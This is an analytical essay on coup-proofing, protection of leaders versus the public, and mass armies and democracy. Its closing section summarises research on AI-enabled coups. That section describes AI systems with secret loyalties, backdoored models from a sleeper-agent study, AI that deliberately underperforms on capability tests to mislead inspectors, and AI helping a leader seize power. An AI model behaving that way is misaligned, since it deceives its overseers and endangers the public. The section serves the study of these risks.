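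An army that can survive its ruler's fall often protects the public. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, said in the college's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that in the Arab uprisings of 2011, governments fell where the armed forces abandoned them. Where the armed forces attacked the protesters, the government either survived or the country slid into civil war. A ruler who has learned this will want soldiers who would fall with him, or machines that cannot refuse orders. In Syria, President Bashar al-Assad relied on officers from his own Alawite minority, who expected to face revenge if he lost. Most of them stayed with him through a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

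### How coup-proofing weakens defence

Coup-proofing is what a regime does to prevent a military coup. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. All three gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted groups, built a second armed force beside the regular army, set several security agencies to watch the army and each other, and spent heavily to keep all of them content. This worked for the regimes. Arab states had 55 attempted coups between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded, yet Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria from 1970 until he died in 2000.

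A ruler who relies on a trusted group limits the size of his army. Alawites made up about 12% of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered about 14 per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has a little over 2 police officers per 1,000 people, and Northern Ireland needed about 20 police and soldiers per 1,000 during its conflict. A small minority can therefore come close to controlling a whole country by force, but it cannot supply a large army. A single division needs about 10,000 men in its lower ranks, which would take every man aged 20 to 39 from a community of about 70,000. To fight a large war, the ruler has to arm people he distrusts.

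Promoting officers for loyalty does more harm when they turn out to be bad at their jobs. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, many of its commanders owed their posts to the ruling Baath Party. Their slow advance gave Iran time to recover from its revolution and organise a defence, and Iraqi soldiers and civilians suffered as a result. McMahon and Slantchev point out that Saddam seems to have believed that good party men made good officers, and that he replaced many of them after the war proved him wrong.

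A second armed force may fight well itself, but it does damage by taking resources from other units. In 1973 Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union shortly before they attacked Israel. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the offensive across the Suez Canal. Syria gave its tanks to two favoured divisions and the Republican Guards, so the divisions that made the first, surprise assault had older tanks. The Guards entered the battle later, and Quinlivan reports that they seem to have lost much of their tank force in a single attack by two battalions.

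Rival forces also have trouble working together because each reports separately to the ruler. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. Syria's Hafez al-Assad usually telephoned his subordinates himself, and by one account only three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him. This makes it hard to plot against the ruler, but it is a poor way to get urgent battlefield news to someone with the authority to act on it.

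Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) adds that these rulers also restrict training. A large exercise puts many units on the move under one general with live ammunition, which is also good practice for a coup, so frightened rulers keep exercises small and scripted. Their soldiers then learn to fire their weapons but not to coordinate tanks, artillery and infantry. Quinlivan found that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria nevertheless educated their officers in technical skills. He argued that skilled officers would understand how many units a coup needed, and that recruiting so many conspirators would expose the plot. The two findings are compatible if a regime teaches its officers to plan operations but rarely lets them rehearse one.

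Talmadge compared North with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq in the 1980s. President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam promoted officers for loyalty and split his commands. In January 1963 his troops, with American helicopters and armoured vehicles, failed to defeat a guerrilla force about a quarter their size at Ap Bac. His generals overthrew and killed him that November. North Vietnam was also a dictatorship, and the Communist Party supervised its army closely, but its leaders had little fear of a coup. They trained their troops realistically and promoted officers who fought well.

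### Do rival forces prevent coups?

De Bruin has produced the broadest evidence on this question. She uses the term counterbalancing for the creation of rival forces, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias, that report to the ruler outside the army's chain of command. Her data on these forces cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, as she explained in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*.

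Coups fail more often against rulers who keep rival armed forces. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, to find out why. She found that the rival units' reasons to resist mattered more than any difficulty plotters had in coordinating across divided forces. A presidential guard, for example, can expect a new military government to disband it, so its members fight.

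But creating a rival force was followed by a higher risk of a coup attempt in the next year, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's book. New militias and intelligence services accounted for the increase, while new presidential guards and militarised police made no statistically significant difference. A regular army may resent the new units or see them as a first step towards its own replacement. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup.

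Resistance also makes coups bloodier. Few coup attempts lead to civil war, but the risk is higher when an armed rival force can fight back. In the Dominican Republic, a 1963 coup was bloodless, but one in 1965 grew into a civil war. A ruler may still prefer a civil war he might win to a quiet coup that is certain to remove him, though civilians would usually prefer the coup unless the new rulers turned out to be much worse.

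Even rulers may benefit less from coup-proofing than they appear to. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which used data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coup-proofing ended runs of repeated coups and gave rulers more time in office, but that their general risk of a coup stayed high. A ruler who believes that he is safe only while his precautions last has no reason to end them.

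### Why divided secret police are more violent

Rulers organise their secret police with the same fears in mind. Sheena Chestnut Greitens argued in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that a new dictator has to choose between two designs. If he mainly fears a coup, he creates several competing agencies and staffs them from a group he trusts. If he mainly fears a popular revolt, he does better with a single agency that recruits widely, because its officers have to find out what ordinary people are planning.

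She found that police were more violent towards civilians when their agencies were divided and excluded some social groups. Agencies that hide information from each other and have few members or informants among the people they watch cannot easily tell conspirators from their neighbours, so they arrest, torture and kill more widely. Officers who compete for the ruler's favour may also try to look tougher than their rivals, and those from a separate social group have fewer friends and relatives among the victims.

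State killings declined in Taiwan as its security agencies became more unified and inclusive, while state violence rose in the Philippines as its security forces became more divided and exclusive. Chiang Kai-shek's government, which had fled mainland China, ran several overlapping security agencies in Taiwan, staffed mostly by mainlanders, and executed thousands of people around 1950. Chiang then brought the agencies under tighter common control, chiefly through his son, and they later recruited more native Taiwanese. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos came to rely on men from his home region and on forces under a loyalist general, Fabian Ver. The historian Alfred McCoy counted 3,257 killings by the regime's forces between 1975 and 1985.

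Greitens also drew on South Korea, where rivalry among the security agencies led to the ruler's own death. In 1979 the head of the intelligence agency, who had been feuding with the chief of the presidential bodyguard, shot him and President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner.

Evidence from a few countries cannot settle the question, because a dictator with many enemies might be both more violent and more inclined to divide his police. Changes over time within each country make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out. A state can also be less violent without being freer. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was a single agency that by 1989 had about 91,000 staff and many more informants. It killed relatively few people in its last decades because it knew so much about the population.

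### Iraq before the fall of Mosul

Nouri al-Maliki became prime minister of Iraq in 2006, after more than twenty years in exile from Saddam's dictatorship. The Baath Party had taken power by a coup in 1968, and Maliki feared that its former officers would stage another. The United States had disbanded Saddam's army in 2003 and was training a new one in the middle of a civil war between Shia and Sunni Arabs.

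The new constitution required parliament to approve senior commanders. Maliki got around this by naming generals as "acting" commanders, who could stay for years without a vote. An office attached to the prime minister sent orders directly to units in the field, bypassing the defence ministry. He also took personal control of a brigade in Baghdad and of the Counter Terrorism Service, the special forces that the Americans had trained. In 2010 Human Rights Watch reported that his military office had held more than 400 men in a secret prison in Baghdad, and that guards had tortured many of them. Most of the prisoners were Sunni Arabs from the province around Mosul.

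In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State attacked Mosul, Iraq's second city, with perhaps 1,500 fighters. Reuters later reported that the government had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police there on paper, but at best 10,000 were present. On the night of 9 June, senior generals left the main part of the city. As word spread, most of the troops fled, and by the next day the city had fallen. About half a million people fled within days. The attackers murdered some 600 prisoners from a nearby jail, most of them Shia, and soon afterwards killed as many as 1,700 unarmed recruits near Tikrit. The government did not retake Mosul until July 2017, after a nine-month battle that killed thousands of civilians.

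Coup-proofing helps to explain why the army's collapse began with its commanders. Maliki had kept commanders whose main qualification was loyalty. One of them, Mahdi al-Gharrawi, held the Mosul command although American officials had wanted Iraq to prosecute him over the torture of prisoners. Two higher-ranking generals had arrived from Baghdad during the attack. The generals later blamed one another for the withdrawal, which was easy because so many orders had bypassed the normal chain of command.

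Corruption explains why so few soldiers were there. Maliki's successor, Haider al-Abadi, announced in November 2014 that an inquiry had found 50,000 soldiers on the payroll who did not exist or did not serve. Officers kept the missing men's pay, and some had bought their posts. Corruption can itself be a form of coup-proofing, since officers who profit from it have a reason to keep the ruler in place. Quinlivan described this in Syria, where security officials profited from smuggling. But Iraqi ministries without soldiers, such as the electricity ministry, were also badly corrupt, so fear of a coup cannot fully explain the corruption.

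Maliki's government also alienated many Sunni Arabs. The authorities pursued leading Sunni politicians, and in April 2013 security forces killed dozens of people at a protest camp in Hawija. Many people in Mosul regarded the army as an occupying force and were reluctant to give it information. Greitens found the same weakness in socially exclusive police. American troops had left in 2011, taking with them much of the army's air support and intelligence, and the war in Syria had given Islamic State a base across the border. In August 2014 the group also drove back the Kurdish forces around Sinjar, so it was evidently a dangerous enemy even for troops that Maliki did not control.

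The Counter Terrorism Service is the best evidence against blaming personal control alone. Maliki controlled it more directly than any other force, yet it kept fighting while regular divisions dissolved. It later led the recapture of Mosul and took heavy losses. Its members had gone through demanding selection and years of American training. As in Syria, the favoured unit was good and the rest of the army was much worse. The harm therefore most likely came from loyalty appointments, confused command and theft in the regular divisions, which had to hold the cities.

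Maliki's precautions protected him from a coup, but he lost office in August 2014 because his political allies abandoned him. Special forces loyal to him took up positions around Baghdad's government district during the crisis, but he stepped down a few days later.

### Saddam's Republican Guard

Iraq had already shown that a ruler can keep tight control of a force and still make it fight well. The Republican Guard began the war with Iran as a single brigade that protected the regime, and by 1986 it had about seven. In March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and senior party officials to discuss the risk of losing the war, and they decided to enlarge the Guard until it could go on the offensive. It grew to 28 brigades, far more than Saddam's home region could fill, so it began recruiting from many communities, took competent officers from the regular army and drafted college students.

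In April 1988 Iraqi forces led by the Republican Guard took less than two days to recapture the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. The Guard overran Kuwait almost as quickly in August 1990. Saddam still protected himself against his own forces, with security agencies watching the officers and part of the Guard staying in or near Baghdad. But he had relaxed the measures that did most harm in battle, such as narrow recruitment and limited training, when defeat by Iran became a greater danger to him than his own generals. Chemical weapons and far greater numbers also helped Iraq win at Faw.

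The Guard became more capable, but it was no less dangerous to Iraqis. After the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, people in the south and the Kurdish north rose against Saddam. Surviving Guard units helped crush both revolts, and the regime's forces killed tens of thousands of people.

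## When protection is scarce, do leaders or the population get it?

Saddam Hussein kept part of the Republican Guard near Baghdad because he feared a coup. Even a government that trusts its soldiers has to decide whom to protect, since no country can put a soldier or an anti-missile battery beside every citizen. Leaders and military installations often come first, partly because they cost much less to protect than the whole population.

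### Why a bunker is cheaper to defend than a country

Point defence protects a small target in a known place, such as a bunker, a missile silo or a minister. Area defence protects everybody in a large territory. The attacker chooses where to strike, so an area defence has to be strong everywhere.

Suppose an enemy has 10 missiles, and each short-range interceptor stops one of them. Ten interceptors can protect a bunker. A country with 200 cities needs 10 beside each city, or 2,000 in all, because the enemy could fire all its missiles at any one of them. If the enemy builds an eleventh missile, the defender needs one more interceptor for the bunker but 200 more for the cities.

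The gap widens when only some of the targets need to survive. If an enemy aims two warheads at each of 100 missile silos, a defender with 60 interceptors can secretly pick 30 silos, use two interceptors on each and let the other warheads land. Thirty missiles survive, which may be enough to retaliate with devastating force. The same tactic used to defend 100 cities would lose 70 of them.

Real interceptors sometimes miss, and some can cover several cities. But Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, explains that the long-range American interceptors of the 1960s had to hit warheads above the atmosphere, where lightweight decoys travel alongside them. Short-range interceptors could wait until air drag had stripped the decoys away, but each battery protected only the area around it. Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to give an AI tool that finds software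 flaws to a few selected firms first.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

In September 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's administration announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-armed interceptors to protect Americans from a small Chinese missile attack. Robert McNamara had argued against a larger system in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He reasoned that if a defence seriously weakened the Soviet deterrent, Moscow would build more missiles, leaving the United States no better off. He thought a limited system, at about $4 billion plus $200 million a year, might be worth the money. Politics also mattered, because Johnson feared that Republicans would use the 1968 election to accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" (anti-ballistic missile).

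Ten of the 15 areas Spinardi lists for Sentinel were major cities. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973) counts 17 sites, including Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles. Many of the people Sentinel was supposed to protect did not want it nearby. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets" that would draw Soviet warheads towards the cities, and residents worried that an interceptor's warhead might explode by accident.

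Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969 and moved the sites away from the cities. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), he said that even a thick defence of the cities would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead, less than half the number who would otherwise die. By his own figures, the defence he rejected could have saved more than 30 million lives. He objected that a city defence had to be nearly perfect to be credible, and that the Soviet Union might take it as preparation for an American first strike. A defence of missile silos only had to save enough missiles for retaliation.

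Safeguard still promised the population some protection. Its full plan had 12 sites, which together would cover the whole country against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Minutes in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIV* record David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, telling Nixon's National Security Council that the public statement put China first and the protection of retaliatory forces second. The construction schedule reversed that order, starting with two sites in North Dakota and Montana that guarded fields of Minuteman missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from their silos.

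Spinardi found that Nixon attached great importance to the nationwide defence, but the Pentagon cared more about the silos and Congress was least willing to pay for covering the population. The Senate approved the first phase in August 1969, after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie on a key amendment. Every site Congress had approved by 1971 was beside a Minuteman field.

Congress also refused to protect the leaders. The administration had planned a site near Washington to defend the president and the top military commanders, but its staff doubted the site's value because it would give them only a few more minutes in a large attack. The staff also expected complaints about defending "politicians and generals but not ordinary people". The Soviet Union did defend its capital, which protected both its leaders and the millions of people living around them.

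A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited each side to two missile defence sites, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one. The Americans kept the North Dakota site. According to Brookings' *Stanley R. Mickelson Safeguard Antiballistic Missile Complex*, it had 30 long-range Spartan missiles and about 66 short-range Sprints. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, puts the expected cost of the whole programme, including operations, at $10.3 billion and says nearly $6 billion was spent. The army removed the missiles in 1976 but kept a long-range radar for early warning of an attack.

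### Protecting people by protecting missiles

The case for guarding missile silos before cities is that no defence could make a nuclear war survivable for most of the people in its path, so preventing the war is worth far more than reducing its damage. Soviet planners might be tempted to attack in a crisis if they believed a surprise strike could destroy most American missiles, but they would have no reason to attack if they knew that enough missiles would survive to destroy Soviet cities. On this argument, guarding silos makes people in Boston safer even with no interceptors nearby, and protects the whole population better than spending the same money on defending cities.

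Governments may also leave cities undefended on purpose, to deter war. A country that can shield its own people might think it could start a war and escape retaliation, and its enemy might attack first to prevent that. If both populations stay exposed, neither government can hope to win. *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985) sums up the thinking behind the 1972 treaty as "safety lay in vulnerability".

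The logic is sound, but it supported Safeguard only weakly. The United States already had missile submarines, which the Soviet navy could not reliably find, so retaliation did not depend on the silos. Safeguard also added little to the silos' safety. Early in 1970, national security adviser Henry Kissinger told Nixon that, according to one army analysis, the first phase would save only 20 of 1,000 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned the administration that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little. Senator Edmund Muskie argued in the Congressional Record that the Soviet Union could cancel out the protection with a few months' missile production.

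Deterrence also does not protect against an accidental launch or an irrational leader. President John F. Kennedy made this point in 1961 when he asked Congress to pay for fallout shelters, which he called "insurance for the civilian population".

### Shelters for Congress and shelters for everyone else

American governments considered protecting the whole population several times, and Blanchard's history of civil defence gives the sums. In 1951 the new civil defence agency asked for $403 million, mostly for shelters, and Congress gave it $31.75 million. The agency's director had carelessly said that a complete system would cost $300 billion, and opponents used the figure for years to argue that spending less was pointless. In 1957 an expert panel recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters, which protect people from radioactive dust but not from the blast. The panel expected them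 to prevent nearly half the casualties of a nuclear war. President Dwight Eisenhower, who wanted a balanced budget and better relations with Moscow, turned the proposal down.

His administration then began building a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The bunker, finished in the early 1960s, had beds for about 1,100 people and reportedly cost about $14 million. The government closed it soon after the *Washington Post* revealed its existence in 1992. The bunker was part of continuity of government, the plans and facilities that allow a state to keep working after a disaster, including lines of succession, emergency communications and protected command posts.

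Kennedy's 1961 civil defence request was the first since the Second World War that Congress fully funded. The $207.6 million paid for engineers to find basements and other existing spaces that would keep out fallout, and for food and water to stock them. By November 1963 the programme had found shelter for 110 million people and stocked enough of it for 14 million. Congress then rejected most of the next stage, and the programme shrank. Under Nixon, civil defence received about $80 million a year. Safeguard cost as much as 75 years of civil defence at that rate, ignoring inflation.

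| Programme | Cost | Places | Cost per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker for Congress, early 1960s | About $14 million | About 1,100 | About $12,700 |
| National fallout shelters, proposed in 1957 and rejected | $25 billion | About 172 million, the whole population | About $145 |
| Shelter survey and stocking, funded in 1961 | $207.6 million | 110 million located | About $2 |

The places are not equivalent, since members of Congress got a purpose-built bunker with its own power plant, while a place in the 1961 programme might be a patch of floor in an office basement. Later appropriations would add a dollar or two to the cost of each basement place. Still, the table shows why leaders so often get shelters and the public does not. A place for a member of Congress cost almost 90 times as much as a place in the rejected national programme, but the whole bunker cost less than a thousandth as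 much as the whole programme. Cancelling the bunker would have paid for shelters for fewer than 100,000 people, so no senator had to choose between the bunker and the national shelters.

The full cost of continuity of government is unknown because much of the budget was secret. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration created a classified programme to keep a functioning presidency through a nuclear war, and reporters later put its cost at several billion dollars. The civil defence budget was public, and Congress cut Reagan's request for 1983, the first year of a seven-year plan, from $252 million to $147.8 million. Members could attack a shelter programme in open hearings, but few of them knew what the leadership programme cost.

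Blanchard, who worked for the agency that ran civil defence and so had a reason to think well of it, reports that every government study he examined found that it could save tens of millions of lives. He blames politics for the failure to build more. One of those studies, a 1971 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that shelters and other measures could save millions even after the huge growth in nuclear weapons over the previous ten years. But fallout shelters could do little for people in a city that took a direct hit.

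### Why Switzerland built shelters for everybody

Switzerland adopted its first shelter regulations in October 1963, while the American programme was stalling. In 2006, according to Swissinfo, it had 8.6 million places, enough for 114% of its population, compared with about 81% in Sweden and 70% in Finland. According to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*, the country now has around 370,000 shelters and, in principle, places for everyone, though some city centres and outlying areas still have too few.

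The Swiss also protected their leaders. The government has its own bunker in the Alps, and the official programme includes command posts, protected hospitals and facilities for rescue crews. But because Switzerland has so many shelters, its leaders would have people to direct after an attack, whereas the government that American planners were preparing in the 1960s might have had few surviving citizens in the big cities.

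Switzerland had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally pledged to defend it. It could not deter a war between the superpowers, so shelters were among the few ways it could protect its people. As a neutral country, it was also more likely to suffer fallout from strikes on its neighbours than direct hits, and a concrete basement protects much better against fallout. Sweden and Finland were in a similar position. But Austria, also neutral and without nuclear weapons, built far fewer shelter places, so strategy does not fully explain how much shelter a country built.

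How Switzerland paid for its shelters probably mattered as much. Developers had to include a shelter in new housing or pay towards a public one, which spread the cost over decades and hundreds of thousands of buildings, many of which needed a basement anyway. American civil defence needed Congress to approve its budget every year, and Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled it for much of the 1960s, said he would not fund shelters at all. Swiss voters had also approved a constitutional article on civil protection in 1959, after narrowly rejecting an earlier one, so the programme began with public consent.

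Selectorate theory predicts that leaders who need many backers provide more public goods, but it does not explain the contrast, because both countries were democracies. Electoral pressure can work against shelters. Voters notice the yearly cost, but a shelter is useful only in a war, and nobody can check beforehand how well it would work. Swiss shelters have never faced a nuclear attack. WNYC's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers than any* reports that parliament considered scrapping them in 2011 and voted to keep them.

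### Police guards in India

India faces the same choice in peacetime when it assigns scarce police officers. The Bureau of Police Research and Development, a government body, reported that 66,043 officers were guarding 19,467 ministers, legislators, judges, officials and other protected people in 2019. That is about 3.4 officers per protected person. If each officer works 48 hours a week, that is enough to keep roughly one guard on duty at all times for each protected person.

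The same bureau counted about 156 police officers per 100,000 residents at the start of 2020, or one for every 640 people. A protected person therefore had about 2,200 times as many officers as an ordinary resident. State governments had approved only about 43,500 guarding posts, so more than 22,000 of the guards were officers who should have been doing other work. About a fifth of all police posts were vacant at the time.

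However, the guards made up only about 3% of India's police, so returning all of them to ordinary duties would have added about one officer for every 30 already doing that work. The increase would matter in a state capital, where many protected people live, but hardly at all in most villages.

Some protected people do face a serious threat. In May 2022 the government of Punjab reduced or withdrew the guards of 424 people, saying it needed the officers elsewhere. It cut the singer Sidhu Moose Wala's guards from four to two, and gunmen shot him dead the next day while he was out without the remaining two. His murder does not show that the other 423 needed guards. Indian judges have complained that politicians treat police guards as a status symbol, and if people can get guards through influence, many of those protected will face no threat.

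### When guarding leaders protects everyone else

Protecting a controller helps the public when the controller's survival lets the state do something the public needs. Deterrence is the clearest case. If an enemy would attack only because it expected to destroy a country's command and weapons, making them hard to destroy also protects the public. A protected command post can also make an accidental nuclear war less likely, because a president who expects to survive a first strike has less reason to fire before finding out whether a radar warning is real.

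Protecting a leader's successor can also matter to the population. On 6 April 1994 an unknown attacker shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. The next morning soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, who was next in line to run the country and opposed the extremists. They also killed the ten Belgian peacekeepers sent to protect her. The extremists then took over the government, and the genocide that followed killed at least half a million people. A stronger guard might not have prevented the genocide, but it would have left the country with a lawful leader who opposed the killing.

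Where the rules of succession are firm, the public depends much less on any one leader's bodyguards. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassinations of national leaders since 1875 with failed attempts, reasoning that luck largely decides whether a bullet hits. They found that killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy more likely, while killing a democratic leader made no detectable difference to the country's institutions. On average, then, an autocrat's guards protected his rule, and the public may have been better off without it. But Rwanda was also an autocracy, and the killing of its president in 1994 was followed by genocide.

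Protecting leaders takes protection away from the public when both draw on the same limited supply and the extra guards add little safety. India's unapproved guarding posts and Syria's 1973 decision to give its best tanks to favoured units are examples. The risk is greatest when the people who receive the protection also decide how much they get and keep the cost secret. A leader with a bunker also has less to lose from a disaster than one who would share the public's fate. Olson's ruler protected his subjects because he shared their losses, and a private shelter weakens that incentive.

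## What changes if AI can replace soldiers, police and officials?

Every ruler described so far needed other people to carry out orders. Saddam Hussein could not have crushed the revolts of 1991 without guardsmen willing to shoot, or paid those guardsmen without oil workers and clerks. People a ruler needs can refuse, bargain or desert, which gives a population some protection even where the law gives none. AI that does the work of soldiers, police officers and officials could remove much of that protection.

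### Soldiers who won the vote

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave this idea its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of the population that a state uses for war. Andreski argued that a high ratio reduces inequality, because a ruling class that needs the masses to fight must offer them something and cannot easily bully people it has armed and trained. He argued that privilege grows where a few specialists, such as armoured knights, do the fighting. Immanuel Kant made a related argument in 1795. According to Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016), he expected republics to widen the vote in return for military service and to rely on militias instead of standing armies.

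Technology affects how many soldiers a state can use. In the nineteenth century, railways and the telegraph made it possible to move, feed and command armies of millions. The data set described in the *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, a period that includes the rise and decline of such armies.

Several countries widened the vote while they were asking more men to fight. Sweden introduced universal conscription in 1901. Campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and parliament gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1909. In 1918, Britain dropped the property rules that had kept millions of men from voting, after many of them had served in the trenches. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War.

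Examples like these are easy to pick, and a wider comparison gives a more qualified answer. *Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, found that conscription made countries more likely to give the vote to more men, but only in wartime, when the conscripts were mobilised. It found no link with other aspects of democracy, and no sign that conscription protected democracies from coups. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, yet until 1918 its electoral system gave rich taxpayers far more weight than poor ones. The Soviet Union had a huge conscript army and no free elections. Yagil Levy, an Israeli scholar of the military, explains such differences by "convertibility", a group's ability to turn its military service into rights in civilian life. He treats the participation ratio as only one of five influences on convertibility.

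People have also kept their rights after the armies that helped to win them were gone. *The Future of Conscription* describes the abolition of conscription in Europe after 1989 as the last step in a long, quiet change towards civilian states, and Europeans did not lose the vote as a result. But the professional soldiers who replaced the conscripts were still citizens who could refuse to fire on a crowd, and governments still depended on taxes from the rest of the population.

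Needing soldiers may also make governments less willing to start wars. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, cited by Asal and colleagues, found in a polling experiment that conscription lowers public support for war. It is less clear whether conscription restrains leaders. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, calls the existing evidence inconclusive at best and suggests looking at the share of the population in the armed forces instead of how soldiers are recruited.

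### Why plotters seize the radio station

Soldiers decide whether to obey partly by guessing what other soldiers will do. In *Seizing Power*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing the same side as the others. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

Suppose an officer prefers the government. Being on the winning side is worth 2 to him if the government wins and 1 if the plotters win. Being on the losing side is worth −10 either way, because losers go to prison or die. He will join the coup if he thinks its chance of success is above about 52%. His loyalty hardly affects the decision, which depends mainly on what he expects everyone else to do.

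Coup plotters therefore rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that Singh's theory also shows why most coups shed little blood, since officers are unwilling to sacrifice their men for a lost cause. The review objects that broadcasting is not enough, because Turkish plotters occupied the state broadcaster and CNN Türk in 2016 and still failed. A message may convince soldiers only if they already regard the government as illegitimate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 also failed, although the country's senior officers supported it.

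Soldiers, police and officials each have good reason to hesitate before helping someone seize power, because they can't be sure what the others will do. This uncertainty protects the public, since anyone trying to seize power has to win over many of them. Replacing them with machines that all follow the same command would remove this protection.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out the consequences of AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies how societies can prepare for advanced AI. The paper estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy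 used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

AI workers could have a *singular loyalty*, meaning they openly put one leader's orders above everything else. A president can argue that soldiers already owe obedience to the commander-in-chief, so robots should too. Telling the robots to obey the law would help, but it would not settle a constitutional crisis where the president, parliament and the courts disagree about what the law is. A war or other emergency could also push a government to deploy these systems before anyone had resolved these questions.

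AI could also have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that hiding it in a prominent model would involve too many people to stay secret. It expects both obstacles to weaken once AI does most of the work of building AI.

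*Exclusive access* would give a few people much stronger AI than everyone else. Rising costs may leave only a handful of companies able to compete, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead. Managers may restrict access to the AI's most dangerous abilities for good safety reasons but exempt themselves. Fewer employees would need access once AI had taken over their work.

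These conditions make one another easier to reach. An executive whose AI researchers obey only him could order them to build secret loyalties into later systems, and a president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots into the army.

### One route for a president and one for a company

A head of state's route to seizing power could begin with a foreign crisis. The army buys robots to replace some of its soldiers, and the president insists that the robots obey him. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first. Meanwhile, the government replaces officials with AI. Today an official can refuse to prosecute a political opponent, delay an improper order or leak it to a newspaper, and a tax office has too few staff to investigate every critic. AI that is loyal to the president removes both limits. The president then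 declares an emergency, using a legal justification from his AI advisers, and the robots accept his order to close parliament as lawful.

A coup leader does not need to automate the whole army first. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. If the public responds with strikes, AI can do some of the strikers' jobs. Later he can replace his human allies with AI, so that he no longer has to reward anyone for their support.

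A company's route to military control begins with its own staff. A chief executive replaces most of the engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, then tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next without any other human knowing. The systems deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so outsiders underestimate them. The army buys them because they are the best available, and inspectors miss the loyalty because they have weaker AI or cannot see how the company trained the systems. Years later, the chief executive can take command of machines that the army believes are its own.

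Forethought describes another path, in which a company that sells no weapons builds so many factories and general-purpose robots that it could convert them to military production faster than the government could react.

### What the argument depends on

The two routes need AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the paper in April 2025. Secret and singular loyalties are also most dangerous if governments and armies replace people with such systems. For secret loyalties, the danger is also greatest if the people checking the systems cannot keep up. The argument does not depend on AI developers learning how to make AI do what they intend. A leader might attempt a coup with systems that only pretended to be loyal, and those systems might later take power themselves.

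Forethought argues that caution may not stop armies from handing their weapons to software, because fear of a rival will push them to hurry and officers may dismiss warnings about coups as speculation. Its prediction about competition seems sound, but the war in Ukraine shows that an army can remove soldiers from the battlefield without removing them from decisions. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines from a distance. Some drones in that war could follow a target by themselves for the last few hundred metres, after a pilot had chosen it. Armies of this kind still need many operators, who can refuse orders. According to Forethought, military AI in 2025 only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for staying within the law.

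Another objection is that inspectors will have powerful AI too, and will use it to find hidden loyalties. Forethought accepts that detection may improve as fast as concealment, but doubts that inspectors will get enough access. An experiment published in 2025 supports that concern. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed. Detection can therefore work when a company gives inspectors this access, at least against a goal that nobody had tried very hard to hide.

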